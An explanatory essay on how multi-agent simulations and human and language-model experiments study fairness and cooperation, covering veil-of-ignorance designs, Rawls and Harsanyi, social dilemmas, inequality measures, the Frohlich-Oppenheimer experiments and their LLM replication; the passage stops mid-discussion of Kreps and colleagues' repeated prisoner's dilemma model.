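# Fairness and cooperation in multi-agent simulations with hidden roles and payoffs

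## What a simulation can hide, and how fairness and cooperation are scored

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several artificial agents act in a shared environment and each receives a reward that depends partly on what the others do. Researchers use these models to study cooperation and fairness, which economists and psychologists also study by having people play games for money. In some of these simulations, the agents don't know something that matters to their choices: the position they will hold (rich or poor, upstream or downstream), what the other agents stand to gain, or who belongs to which team. Researchers observe whether the agents share, take turns, keep bargains or exploit one another.

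Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a fairly simple example in which agents move around a map and pick apples. The *state* is everything true of the map at one moment, including the position of each apple and agent. An *observation* is the part of the state that one agent receives, here a window of pixels. An *action* is a move, a turn or a shot from a beam that takes another agent out of the game for 25 steps, and the *reward* is a number the agent receives for picking an apple. Once every agent has acted, the program computes a new state, partly by chance, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Game theorists call this structure a partially observable Markov game. Apples regrow faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the next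 episode.

The agents come in two kinds. A trained agent starts out acting more or less at random. Over many episodes, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. If such an agent shares, it is probably because sharing led to more reward during training or because the designer made sharing part of the reward itself. A language-model agent reads a description of the game and writes a reply, which a program turns into a move. Its behavior depends on the text its developers trained it on and on the wording of the prompt.

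A designer can remove a fact from a trained agent's observations and be fairly confident that it is hidden, unless the agent can infer it. With a language model, the designer controls only the prompt, not what the model learned in training. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, treat the underlying model as information that the agent brings to the experiment and that the experimenter cannot manipulate during the run. They ask researchers to document it as a separate layer. If a model's training text included a good deal of moral philosophy, it may well have included a description of the experiment.

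### Positions, payoffs and teams

A simulation can keep every agent from knowing its own position. The agents choose a rule, such as how to divide income, before learning which position they hold under it. The philosopher John Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance. It tests which rule an agent would accept if it could not tailor the rule to its own advantage. In Rawls's version, the parties know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing of their own characteristics, values or circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains.

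Some evidence suggests that knowing one's position affects one's judgment of fairness. Leong (2014), in *The Prince and the Pauper*, asked 195 people to imagine being one of two identical twins, one raised rich and the other poor, who get the chance to swap places. Sixty per cent called the swap fair when they did not know which twin they were, compared with 16 per cent when they imagined being certain they were the rich twin and 72 per cent when they imagined being certain they were the poor one. These were questionnaire answers with nothing at stake.

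With private payoffs, each agent knows its own payoffs but has to guess the others'. For example, a seller knows the lowest price she would take, but the buyer does not. Simulations of this kind test whether agents can strike a bargain, or keep cooperating, when they can't check what the others claim to want. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, went further by mixing the agents' rewards in random proportions and giving each agent only a noisy reading of the mix, so an agent could be unsure how much another's success counted towards its own reward.

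In games with secret teams, one team knows more than the other about who is on which side. In the party game Mafia, a minority of mafiosi know one another, while the majority, the villagers, do not know anyone else's role. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition on this pattern. Every member of one team knows which team each player is on, and at least some members of the other do not. Researchers use such games to study whether a majority with a common interest can cooperate despite saboteurs among them, and how well the saboteurs can pass for loyal members.

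Game theory models all of this with the Bayesian game. Before play begins, chance assigns each player a *type*, which contains whatever the player knows and the others do not, such as its valuation of a good, its team or its taste for cooperation. Everyone knows the odds of each assignment, but each player sees only its own type. A strategy specifies what to do for every type a player might have, and players revise their estimates of one another's types from the actions they observe. A mafioso's type includes the members of both teams, while a villager's includes only its own role. Behind a veil of ignorance, players must commit to a rule before they learn their own types.

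### The social dilemma

Cooperation is only interesting to measure when agents must give something up to cooperate. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated. Baker used a version in which two agents who cooperate each get a reward R = 2, and two who defect each get P = 0. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T = 4 and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff S = −2. Each cell below gives the row agent's payoff first.

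| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists the conditions that make such a table a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 4 against 2). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. Baker's numbers contain both motives, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

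In this table, defecting earns exactly 2 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so in a single round a selfish agent gains nothing from knowing its partner's type. In the Stag Hunt, which Leibo and colleagues give with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the partner's type does matter, because an agent does best by matching its partner's action. An agent that thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p expects 4p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds one half.

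Types also matter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the number of rounds is fixed and everyone is known to be selfish, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own. Baker cites a result by Kreps and colleagues that players will often cooperate in such a game if they are unsure whether the opponent is selfish or plays tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A selfish player then has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player, since this keeps the opponent cooperating.

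In a simulated world with apples and beams, no single action counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy. They score policies on some behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam at a rival, and class a policy as cooperative if it scores below one threshold and as defecting if it scores above another. Matches between each pairing of the two classes then fill in the four cells of the payoff table. The researchers choose the thresholds, and a policy that falls between them belongs to neither class.

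### Three measures and a worked example

Write x₁, x₂, …, x_N for what N agents have each collected by the end of an episode. Three numbers do most of the work in this literature:

- Total reward: W = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N
- Minimum reward: M = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, x_N
- Gini coefficient: G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2N Σᵢ xᵢ)

The top of the Gini formula adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and the bottom scales the result. Equal rewards give 0, and one agent holding everything gives (N − 1)/N, which approaches 1 as the group grows. Perolat and colleagues report total reward per time step as "efficiency" and 1 − G as "equality".

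Suppose a society has three positions and two possible rules. Rule A pays the positions 12, 10 and 2, and rule B pays them 7, 7 and 6. Under A, the gaps between payoffs are 2, 8 and 10, which add up to 20, or 40 when each pair is counted twice. The Gini coefficient for A is therefore 40 ÷ (2 × 3 × 24), or about 0.28.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 24 | 20 |
| Minimum reward | 2 | 6 |
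| Gini coefficient | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Average pay | 8 | 6.67 |
| Average logarithm of pay | 1.83 | 1.89 |

Suppose an agent chooses between the rules before it learns which position it will hold, with all three equally likely. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only its expected payoff, picks A. An agent with logarithmic utility, for which each extra unit matters less the more it already has, picks B. Square-root utility curves less, and under it A still wins, by 2.68 to 2.58. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off member does best, also selects B.

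The agent with logarithmic utility cares only about its own payoff, and it avoids A because it might be the one who ends up with 2. An agent that chooses B behind a veil may therefore be acting only out of caution, and the choice alone does not show whether its motive is caution or concern for others.

The same formula can describe both motives. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained agents with a utility that combines an agent's own reward with another's: u = (α·r_self^ρ + (1 − α)·r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ). At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum. Lower values of ρ penalise inequality, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity only the smaller reward counts. If one instead reads the two rewards as those of two positions in which a single agent might land, and α as the probability of the first, the same expression describes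 a selfish agent's attitude to risk.

Some designs separate caution from other motives. Leong offered respondents a menu of ways to divide $1 million between the twins, including $800,000 for the rich twin and $200,000 for the poor one, and the same split reversed. For someone with an even chance of being either twin, these are the same gamble, so caution gives no reason to prefer one of them. Yet at even odds, 40 per cent chose the larger share for the poor twin and 22 per cent chose the larger share for the rich one. Unless the respondents misread the odds, something besides caution influenced their choices. An experimenter could also have an agent choose for a group it will not belong to.

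### Rawls and Harsanyi on the same choice

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what a rational person would choose behind a veil. Rawls's parties have no probabilities, and on his account they judge each arrangement by its worst position. This leads to the difference principle, which says that economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and so selects B. Harsanyi's chooser gives every position an equal probability and maximises expected utility, which, as *Original position arguments* explains, corresponds to favouring the highest average utility. The choice between A and B then depends on how utility relates to pay. Harsanyi's chooser takes A if utility equals pay, and B if utility is the logarithm of pay.

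Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job offer there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that was. The income example shows the same problem if we replace B with a rule that pays everyone 3. Maximin still ranks this rule above A, even though it loses 15 of the 24 units, whereas the agent with logarithmic utility switches back to A.

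Harsanyi also had a moral objection. Suppose there is enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets it because they are worse off, even though it would do the other patient far more good. Rawls accepted such implications because he thought overriding one person's interests for a larger total benefit treats that person as a mere means. Harsanyi considered this a forced reading of Kant, since denying someone a resource they have no prior claim to is not using them. He granted that the two theories would lead to much the same recommendations in most situations.

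According to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, much of the later debate concerns whether Rawls can plausibly deny the parties any probabilities. Leong calls a veil without probabilities thick and a veil with them thin. In simulations, a thick veil seems hard to build for trained agents, because an agent meets each position about as often as the program assigns it, and its policy will come to reflect the odds even if its observations never include them. For a language-model agent, the designer can leave the odds out of the prompt, though the model may default to equal odds.

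### Before and after the draw

The timing of the measurement also matters. *Ex ante* fairness is equality of expected payoffs before agents receive their positions, and *ex post* fairness is equality of actual payoffs after the episode ends. If three agents draw lots for the positions, each can expect 8 under rule A, 6.67 under rule B, and 8 under a rule with payoffs of 24, 0 and 0. An even lottery makes any rule fair ex ante, so this standard gives no reason to prefer B.

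Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) state in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that when all players are equally likely to end up in any given situation, the game of choosing plans in advance is the same for every player, even if the players have different abilities and the environment is lopsided. This symmetry doesn't determine how unequal the results will be.

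Rotation goes further than a lottery, because if the agents take turns in the three positions under A, each collects 24 over three episodes and the Gini coefficient of their totals is 0. One agent still gets only 2 in each episode, and whether that matters depends on whether agents can save. An agent that needs 5 to survive an episode gets no help from the 12 it will earn in the next one. Rotation also affects reporting, because a researcher who adds up rewards across episodes before computing the Gini coefficient will get 0, while one who computes it for each episode will get 0.28 from the same data.

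### When cooperation and fairness come apart

If both agents defect in the dilemma above, each gets 0, which is perfectly equal but also the lowest joint result in the table. (The Gini formula then divides zero by zero, so researchers have to set a value by convention.) Something similar happened with human players in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an experiment on a shared resource. The Gini coefficient was lowest after welfare had collapsed, because nobody got anything.

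The opposite case is a high total that leaves an agent out. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports very high collective reward in some runs of Harvest, another apple-picking game, in which one agent had failed to learn to pick apples at all. With one fewer agent harvesting, the others could keep the orchard going more easily. The researchers dropped these runs from their main results and offered an alternative score, the total multiplied by 1 − G. Rule A gets 17.3 on this score and rule B gets 19.3, so B ranks higher even though A has the higher total. The score assumes a particular trade-off between total reward and equality, and other trade-offs are possible.

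Free-riding produces the same pattern in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models wrote the programs that steer ten agents through this game. One method, which refined the prompt rather than the program, reached a positive total of 0.77 per step with an equality score of −1.75. In games with costs, such as cleaning here, equality scores can fall below the usual range of 0 to 1 because the costs can push some agents' rewards below zero. For example, a lone cooperator and a defector in the dilemma, with −2 and 4, have a Gini coefficient of 1.5 and so an equality score of −0.5.

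Efficiency and equality can also rise together. Gallego found that efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54 when Gemini 3.1 Pro received equality and other group measures as feedback, instead of only the average reward. Its instruction was still to maximise reward.

A high total harvest also doesn't prove that the agents cooperated. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained first learned to harvest so fast that they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. The total later recovered to slightly above the random level, while the agents shot at one another increasingly often. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, which gave the apples time to regrow. Inequality rose on maps where agents could shut others out of part of the resource.

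Researchers therefore often measure behaviour directly as well. For Cleanup, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) counts the waste cells that agents clean. Wei and colleagues looked at both behaviour and reward, and their results suggest that the altruistic part of the utility led agents to contribute to the common good, while the fairness part made this behaviour mutual. However, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that many task-specific measures rely on an assumed link between the task and cooperation. In Cleanup, that link fails when teams clean too much. Gallego describes teams that would give up more by adding another cleaner than the extra apples are worth.

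## Agents that choose rules before they know their own position

Rawls and Harsanyi both argued about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and they reached different conclusions. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions with groups of people: that a group behind the veil would agree unanimously, and that it would choose the difference principle, which favours whatever is best for the worst-off. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the full series of 98 experiments with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. In the basic version, 34 groups of five students played for ordinary stakes. Deck and colleagues later repeated this version with language models.

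### How the experiment worked

Each student began alone, with a booklet that described four principles for distributing income:

- **Highest floor:** pick the distribution whose poorest member gets the most. This is Rawls's principle.
- **Highest average:** pick the distribution with the largest average income. This stands for Harsanyi's view.
- **Floor constraint:** pick the highest average among distributions where nobody falls below a stated minimum.
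- **Range constraint:** pick the highest average among distributions where the gap between richest and poorest stays within a stated limit.

A student who wanted one of the last two principles had to name the dollar amount. The students ranked the four principles, said how sure they were, and studied some examples. After passing a required test on the material, they ranked the principles again.

Four paid practice rounds followed. Each offered four income distributions over five income classes. These were the choices in the first round, with incomes in thousands of dollars:

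| | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 28 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Distribution 2 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 23.5 |
| Distribution 3 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 6 | 26 |
| Distribution 4 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 19 |

The student chose a principle, which determined the distribution. Here the highest floor leads to distribution 4, the highest average to distribution 3, and a floor constraint of $10,000 to distribution 2. The student then drew a slip from a bag, which assigned them to an income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Someone who drew the low class in this round got $1.30 if they had chosen the highest floor and $0.60 if they had chosen the highest average. The slip also listed what the student would have received under the other principles. After four rounds, the students ranked the principles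 a third time.

The group then had to choose one principle for all five members, at higher stakes. The experimenters had prepared a set of distributions, but the students didn't know how many there were or what was in them. The students could propose their own principles, and they talked for at least five minutes and about 25 on average. Discussion ended only when everyone voted by secret ballot to end it, and a principle won only if all five supported it against every rival. The experimenters then drew a distribution that fitted the principle and placed each student in an income class at random. If the group could not agree, the experimenters drew from the whole set.

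### Did the students know the odds?

Whether participants know the probability of landing in each class matters because Harsanyi's chooser knows these probabilities and Rawls's parties do not. Deck and colleagues describe this inconsistently. They first say the probabilities of the five classes were known, at 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent, and then say the probabilities were fixed but participants did not know the exact values.

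Frohlich and Oppenheimer reprint the students' handbook, which gives those percentages only in a worked example about calculating payoffs and averages. For the paid rounds, students learned the average income of each distribution but not the share of people in each class, so they did not know the probabilities. They also read in the handbook that the shares would change from round to round.

A student could still have worked out the share of each class in the round above, because the four averages and the fact that the shares add up to 100 per cent give five equations with five unknowns. The only solution is 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, from the high class to the low. With these odds, even the cautious agent with logarithmic utility from the previous section would choose distribution 3, which has the highest average. Probably few students did the algebra. They couldn't have done it in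 the group stage, because they saw no distributions. That makes the group choice a fairly thick veil in Leong's sense, although the practice rounds may have given students some idea of what to expect.

### What the students chose

Of the 34 groups, 23 chose the floor constraint, two the range constraint, one the highest average and one the highest floor. Seven failed to agree. Of the 81 groups that reached a decision across all versions of the experiment, 63 chose the floor constraint, ten the highest average and one the highest floor, which is Rawls's principle.

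Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the highest floor more attractive. In some sessions they widened the gap between high and low incomes in the practice rounds. In others they gave each student a $40 credit and had the group choose how to distribute reductions from it, on the theory that people react more strongly to losses than to gains. Thirty groups experienced one or both changes, and none chose the highest floor. Another six groups used a handbook with every reference to justice removed. Four of these groups still chose the floor constraint, and two chose the highest average.

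The transcripts suggest why the compromise was popular. Students wanted nobody to starve, but they also thought people were entitled to what they earned and would work less if the guaranteed income were too high. Many disliked the range constraint because it limited how much they could make.

The counts overstate how much the groups agreed, because the effect of a floor constraint depends on its amount. In the table above, a floor of $13,000 selects the same distribution as Rawls's principle, and a floor of $6,000 selects the same one as Harsanyi's. The groups chose floors from $2,000 to $24,000, with a median of $12,000. Polish groups set theirs at about $19,700 on average, against $10,000 to $11,500 at the three North American sites. Groups whose members favoured redistribution in general set higher floors, with a correlation of 0.67. So students with different politics often agreed on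 the type of rule, and much of their disagreement was over the amount.

The veil in this experiment also hid much less than Rawls's does. Students did not know which income class they would draw, but they knew their own talents, families and plans, and one mentioned expecting to be rich by fifty. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that background characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in students' initial support for the floor constraint, which they take as a sign that the students reasoned impartially. This is some evidence of impartiality, but the participants were all university students and may have shared traits that the questionnaire did not measure.

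A bigger limitation is that no group knew its members' income classes when it chose, so we can't tell how much the veil contributed. Students might have chosen a floor constraint anyway.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether the agreement would last once people had positions. In further sessions, students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons and were paid by results. Their earnings were then taxed and redistributed under the rule, and the process was repeated until they had done it three times. The group had chosen the rule in some sessions, and the experimenters imposed it in others. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that agreement in a small group may be stable, but that it would be much harder to give everyone in a large society the information and the say that these students had.

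### The same experiment with language models

Deck and colleagues replaced the students with language-model agents in 33 groups. Each agent had a name, a description with instructions to behave like a college student, a bank balance and a limited memory. The agents ranked the principles, went through the four practice rounds and then discussed which principle to adopt.

Several things had to change. The agents' pay was a number in their prompt. They spoke one at a time, in random order, for at most ten rounds by default, and in each round a separate prompt had them assess their strategy in private. The researchers dropped the comprehension test on the grounds that the prompts already ensured understanding. They also removed the option of proposing a new principle, since in their view no new ones had emerged among the students. (Two of the Maryland groups did come up with something a little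 different, a floor that depended on the average income.)

The main comparison used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers then varied the models, and separately the language of the prompts:

| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Floor constraint | Range constraint | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (34) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini models (33) | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
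| Chinese models (33) | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Other US models (33) | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| English prompts (34) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin prompts (34) | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish prompts (34) | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

The floor constraint won in 29 of 33 agent groups and 23 of 34 student groups. Deck and colleagues conclude that agents are more uniform than people, citing the agents' lower rate of disagreement, 9 per cent against 21 per cent.

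However, all seven student groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the experimenters had inadvertently changed the procedure by asking groups to vote after five minutes and ending the session at the first impasse. Students reached unanimity in all 76 of the other experiments that required it. If we leave out the groups that failed to agree, 23 of 27 student groups chose the floor constraint, compared with 29 of 30 agent groups. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The individual rankings are better evidence for uniformity, because they moved towards the group's choice much more strongly among agents than among students. Students' support for the floor constraint rose only from 24.2 to 26.0 after the group decision, on a scale where 30 means that everyone ranks it first.

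The choice of model made a large difference. Groups built on Chinese models (from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba) chose the highest floor 14 times out of 33, against four times for groups built on US models from OpenAI and xAI. With only three models on each side, the gap could reflect size or training methods as easily as culture. The Gemini models, which are also American, never chose the highest floor in the main comparison.

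The prompt language mostly affected whether the agents agreed at all. With Spanish prompts, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement, compared with four of 34 with English prompts. Of the 19 Spanish-language groups that did agree, 17 chose the floor constraint. The Spanish-language agents started with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety during the discussion. The limit on rounds probably mattered too, and some of these groups might have agreed with more time. The Polish students also had their discussions cut short.

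The replication shows which principle these models favour in this setting. Like the original, it has no condition in which the agents know their income class before choosing, so it doesn't show whether hiding their position had any effect. Deck and colleagues describe such results as snapshots because developers keep replacing the models.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran the missing comparison with human participants. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields and earned a bonus for each tree. Some fields were dense and others sparse, so position substantially affected the harvest. Participants believed the other three members were people, but they were bots.

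Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who were worst off at the start. Participants in the veil condition chose before they learned which field was theirs, while those in the control condition already knew.

The researchers ran five online studies with 2,508 participants, or 2,101 after exclusions. In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the control condition. The effect was smaller in two larger, preregistered studies, whose odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2 are probably more reliable estimates. In the second of these, participants steered a character around a simulated field for 60 seconds instead of reading a description of the harvest.

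After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a field that would do better under the other principle. In the first of the large studies, 66 per cent of them stuck with their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent in the control condition. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a reason to switch, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle.

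#### Fairness or caution

Caution alone could explain these choices. To separate caution from fairness, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices. Two raters, who didn't know which condition a participant had been in, marked whether the answer mentioned fairness, equality or equitability, and a third rater settled disagreements. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their attitude to risk. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent.

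This is a large gap, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. One is the participant's explanation of this particular choice, given afterwards, and the other is a general questionnaire about risk. Someone who made a fair choice out of caution might well describe it as fair later.

The last two studies are harder to interpret. In the fourth, the researchers told participants that the rest of the group were bots. The veil still made people more likely to help the worst-off, with an odds ratio of 4.5, even though there was nobody else to be fair to. Mentions of fairness predicted choices less well than before, at 29.8 per cent, but still better than risk attitudes, at 8.9 per cent. In the fifth study, the researchers showed the principles as bar charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", without describing them in words. Participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more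 often than the control group, but the researchers found no significant effect on what they chose. With only 235 people, this study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, if thinking about fairness drives the choice, it is odd that mentions of fairness increased without a clear change in choices.

I would put more weight on a different design by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite. She found that people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. People are cautious in both cases, so something else must explain the difference.

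Most of the participants behind Weidinger's veil chose to help the worst-off, whereas only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose to maximize the lowest income. The options offered may explain much of this difference. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so a person who wanted a decent minimum and then as much growth as possible could not choose that. They suggest testing such mixed principles. The tasks also differed in that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students argued until they agreed, while Weidinger's participants decided alone, and only about how to direct an assistant's help.

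### Asking one model at a time

Many studies of fairness in language models test a single model rather than a group. A researcher describes a situation, asks the model how to divide the resources, and compares the answer with some standard. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, evaluates how well models align with human values.

These studies are easy to repeat, but the role they give the model matters. According to *Fair Like Us?* (2026), earlier work on fair allocation made the model a third-party planner that divided resources among other people. *Fair Like Us?* instead gives the model a share of its own and compares its answers with those of people who faced the same problems.

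Behind a veil of ignorance, an agent chooses rules knowing that it will have a position but not which one. Neither role quite matches this, because a planner has no position and a participant who knows its share has nothing hidden from it. An experiment could give a model the same problem under all three conditions. If the model answered the same way as a planner and behind the veil, but differently when it knew its share, this would suggest that the veil made its choice impartial, as intended. If all three answers were the same, the veil would have had no effect on the model's choice.

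A single answer is also weak evidence of what a group will do. In the replication by Deck and colleagues, each agent ranked the principles before talking to anyone, which was in effect a survey, and then discussed them in a group. Agents given Spanish prompts varied more in the survey, but only the discussion revealed that nearly half of their groups would fail to agree. A survey also can't show whether a model will follow the rule it recommends when doing so is against its interests.

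### A shared fishery

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, restraint does mean giving up immediate gains. Five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The catches then become public and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses and nobody catches anything more. A run lasts at most twelve months, and the main measure is how long the fishery survives.

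When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons in total without depleting it, because the other 50 will double back to 100. That gives each agent ten tons a month, or 120 tons over the year. If they take 12 tons each instead, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is too little for everyone to take 12. If they share out what is left, each ends up with 32 tons in total. Yet in any one month, an agent that takes a little extra keeps all of it and shares the damage with four others, which makes this a social dilemma.

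A veil of ignorance is harder to apply here than in the income experiments. The five fishers all have the same opportunities, so it makes no difference if an agent doesn't know which fisher it will be. A designer could create unequal positions, for example by making one boat bigger, and assign the boats only after the agents agree on quotas. Or the designer could ask each agent to reason as if it might be any of the five.

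If the fishery survived longer under the second approach, it would be hard to tell why. Piatti and colleagues found that agents managed the lake better when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did, even though it hid no information from them. A veil prompt could help in the same way, by drawing attention to the other fishers and to how the total catch affects the fish stock. To test the veil itself, a researcher would need to compare it with a prompt that gives the same reminder but lets the agent know its position.

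### Does a model have anything at stake?

The veil of ignorance works on people because they will have to live with the result. A student who chose the rule with the highest average payoff could end up with 60 cents. Nothing comparable seems to happen to a language model when a prompt tells it that it may be poor. The number that stands for its bank balance goes up or down, and then the program ends. According to this objection, the model is writing what a person in that situation might say, not choosing a rule under uncertainty about its own future.

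One reply is that the students had little at stake either. They earned about one to three dollars in a typical practice round, while Rawls had in mind a person's prospects over a whole life. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that their stakes were far smaller, and their attempts to make the stakes feel higher didn't increase support for the highest floor. I don't find this reply very convincing, because small stakes are still different from none, and a student wants the $1.30 at least a little. The reply does suggest that the results from people depend less on the money than one might expect. Weidinger's fourth study also supports this, since people there helped disadvantaged players they knew were bots.

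Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that having no position might make a language model a better judge of fairness. Critics of Rawls have long doubted that people can set aside who they are. Neuman argues that a model has less to set aside, because it has no single class, race, gender, nationality or biography. Its training has also given it some representation of a vast range of human identities and moral traditions.

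A model can have no biography or personal interest and still lean towards whatever its training favoured. In the replication, the results depended a good deal on which model was used and in what language, which we wouldn't expect to matter much if models were neutral judges. Groups built on Chinese models chose Rawls's principle in 14 of 33 cases, and Gemini groups in the main comparison never did. The researchers had also given each agent the identity of a college student to act out.

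I think the strongest reply is that for some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model has a stake. Deck and colleagues point out that developers are already building systems of several AI agents for tasks such as allocating resources. If we want to know which rules those systems will settle on, their choices are worth studying whatever produces them. But if an agent has nothing to lose, we can't learn from its choice how a self-interested chooser would weigh the risk of being poor, which is what Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about.

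Researchers could test some of this by telling agents their income class before the choice and seeing whether the "rich" ones favour different rules from the "poor" ones. They could also state the odds of each class and then change them. An agent that behaves as if it had a stake should become less concerned about the income floor as its chance of landing there shrinks. Researchers could also make the position matter later in the simulation, for example by giving poorer agents fewer resources for the next task. These tests would show whether a model's choices respond to position in the way the veil of ignorance relies on, though not that the model cares about the outcome.

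### Does the model already know the answer?

The other half of the objection is that a model may have read about the experiment. The full text of *Choosing Justice* is freely available online, including the students' handbook, the income tables and the results. Later papers also cite the research, including *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, which lists an article by the same researchers. Deck and colleagues kept the four principles and the original distributions for the practice rounds, so a model that had seen the book could have recognised the setting and known that groups usually choose the floor constraint. They do not report testing whether this happened.

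The models did not all give the published result, which is some evidence that they weren't simply repeating it. The Chinese models were almost evenly split between two principles. But recall could still explain these differences, because models may differ in how well they remember the book and may recall an English text more readily when the prompt is in English. The English-language groups chose the floor constraint 30 times out of 34 and the Spanish-language groups 17 times. This difference is roughly what we would expect from recall, but it also fits the idea that the models lean differently in different languages.

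The simplest check is to show a model the instructions and ask it to identify the study and state what the participants chose. A model that can't do this could still be influenced by text about the study in its training data, so it would help to change the experiment as well. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's version of the handbook without the word "justice" offers one alternative wording, though it is in the same book. A better version would use new distributions and a new setting, and add principles that the students never considered, so that the published result no longer indicated an answer.

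## Training agents that are unsure whose interests they share

A veil of ignorance hides an agent's own position. A simulation can instead hide what the other agents want, so that an agent can't tell whether its partner is selfish or has some interest in the agent's success. Four economists showed in 1982 that this kind of doubt can make cooperation easier, and researchers have since used it to train agents that cooperate.

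### How doubt can sustain cooperation

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) set out to explain why people in experiments often cooperated for a good part of the game, and earned more by doing so, even though constant defection is the only equilibrium when two players known to be selfish play a fixed number of rounds. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start.

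"Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma" explains why selfish players might cooperate even when they know which round is the last. In its first model, one player assigns a small probability δ to the other being able to play only tit-for-tat. If the other player is in fact selfish, it has a reputation to protect, because failing to return cooperation reveals that it is selfish, and both players defect from then on.

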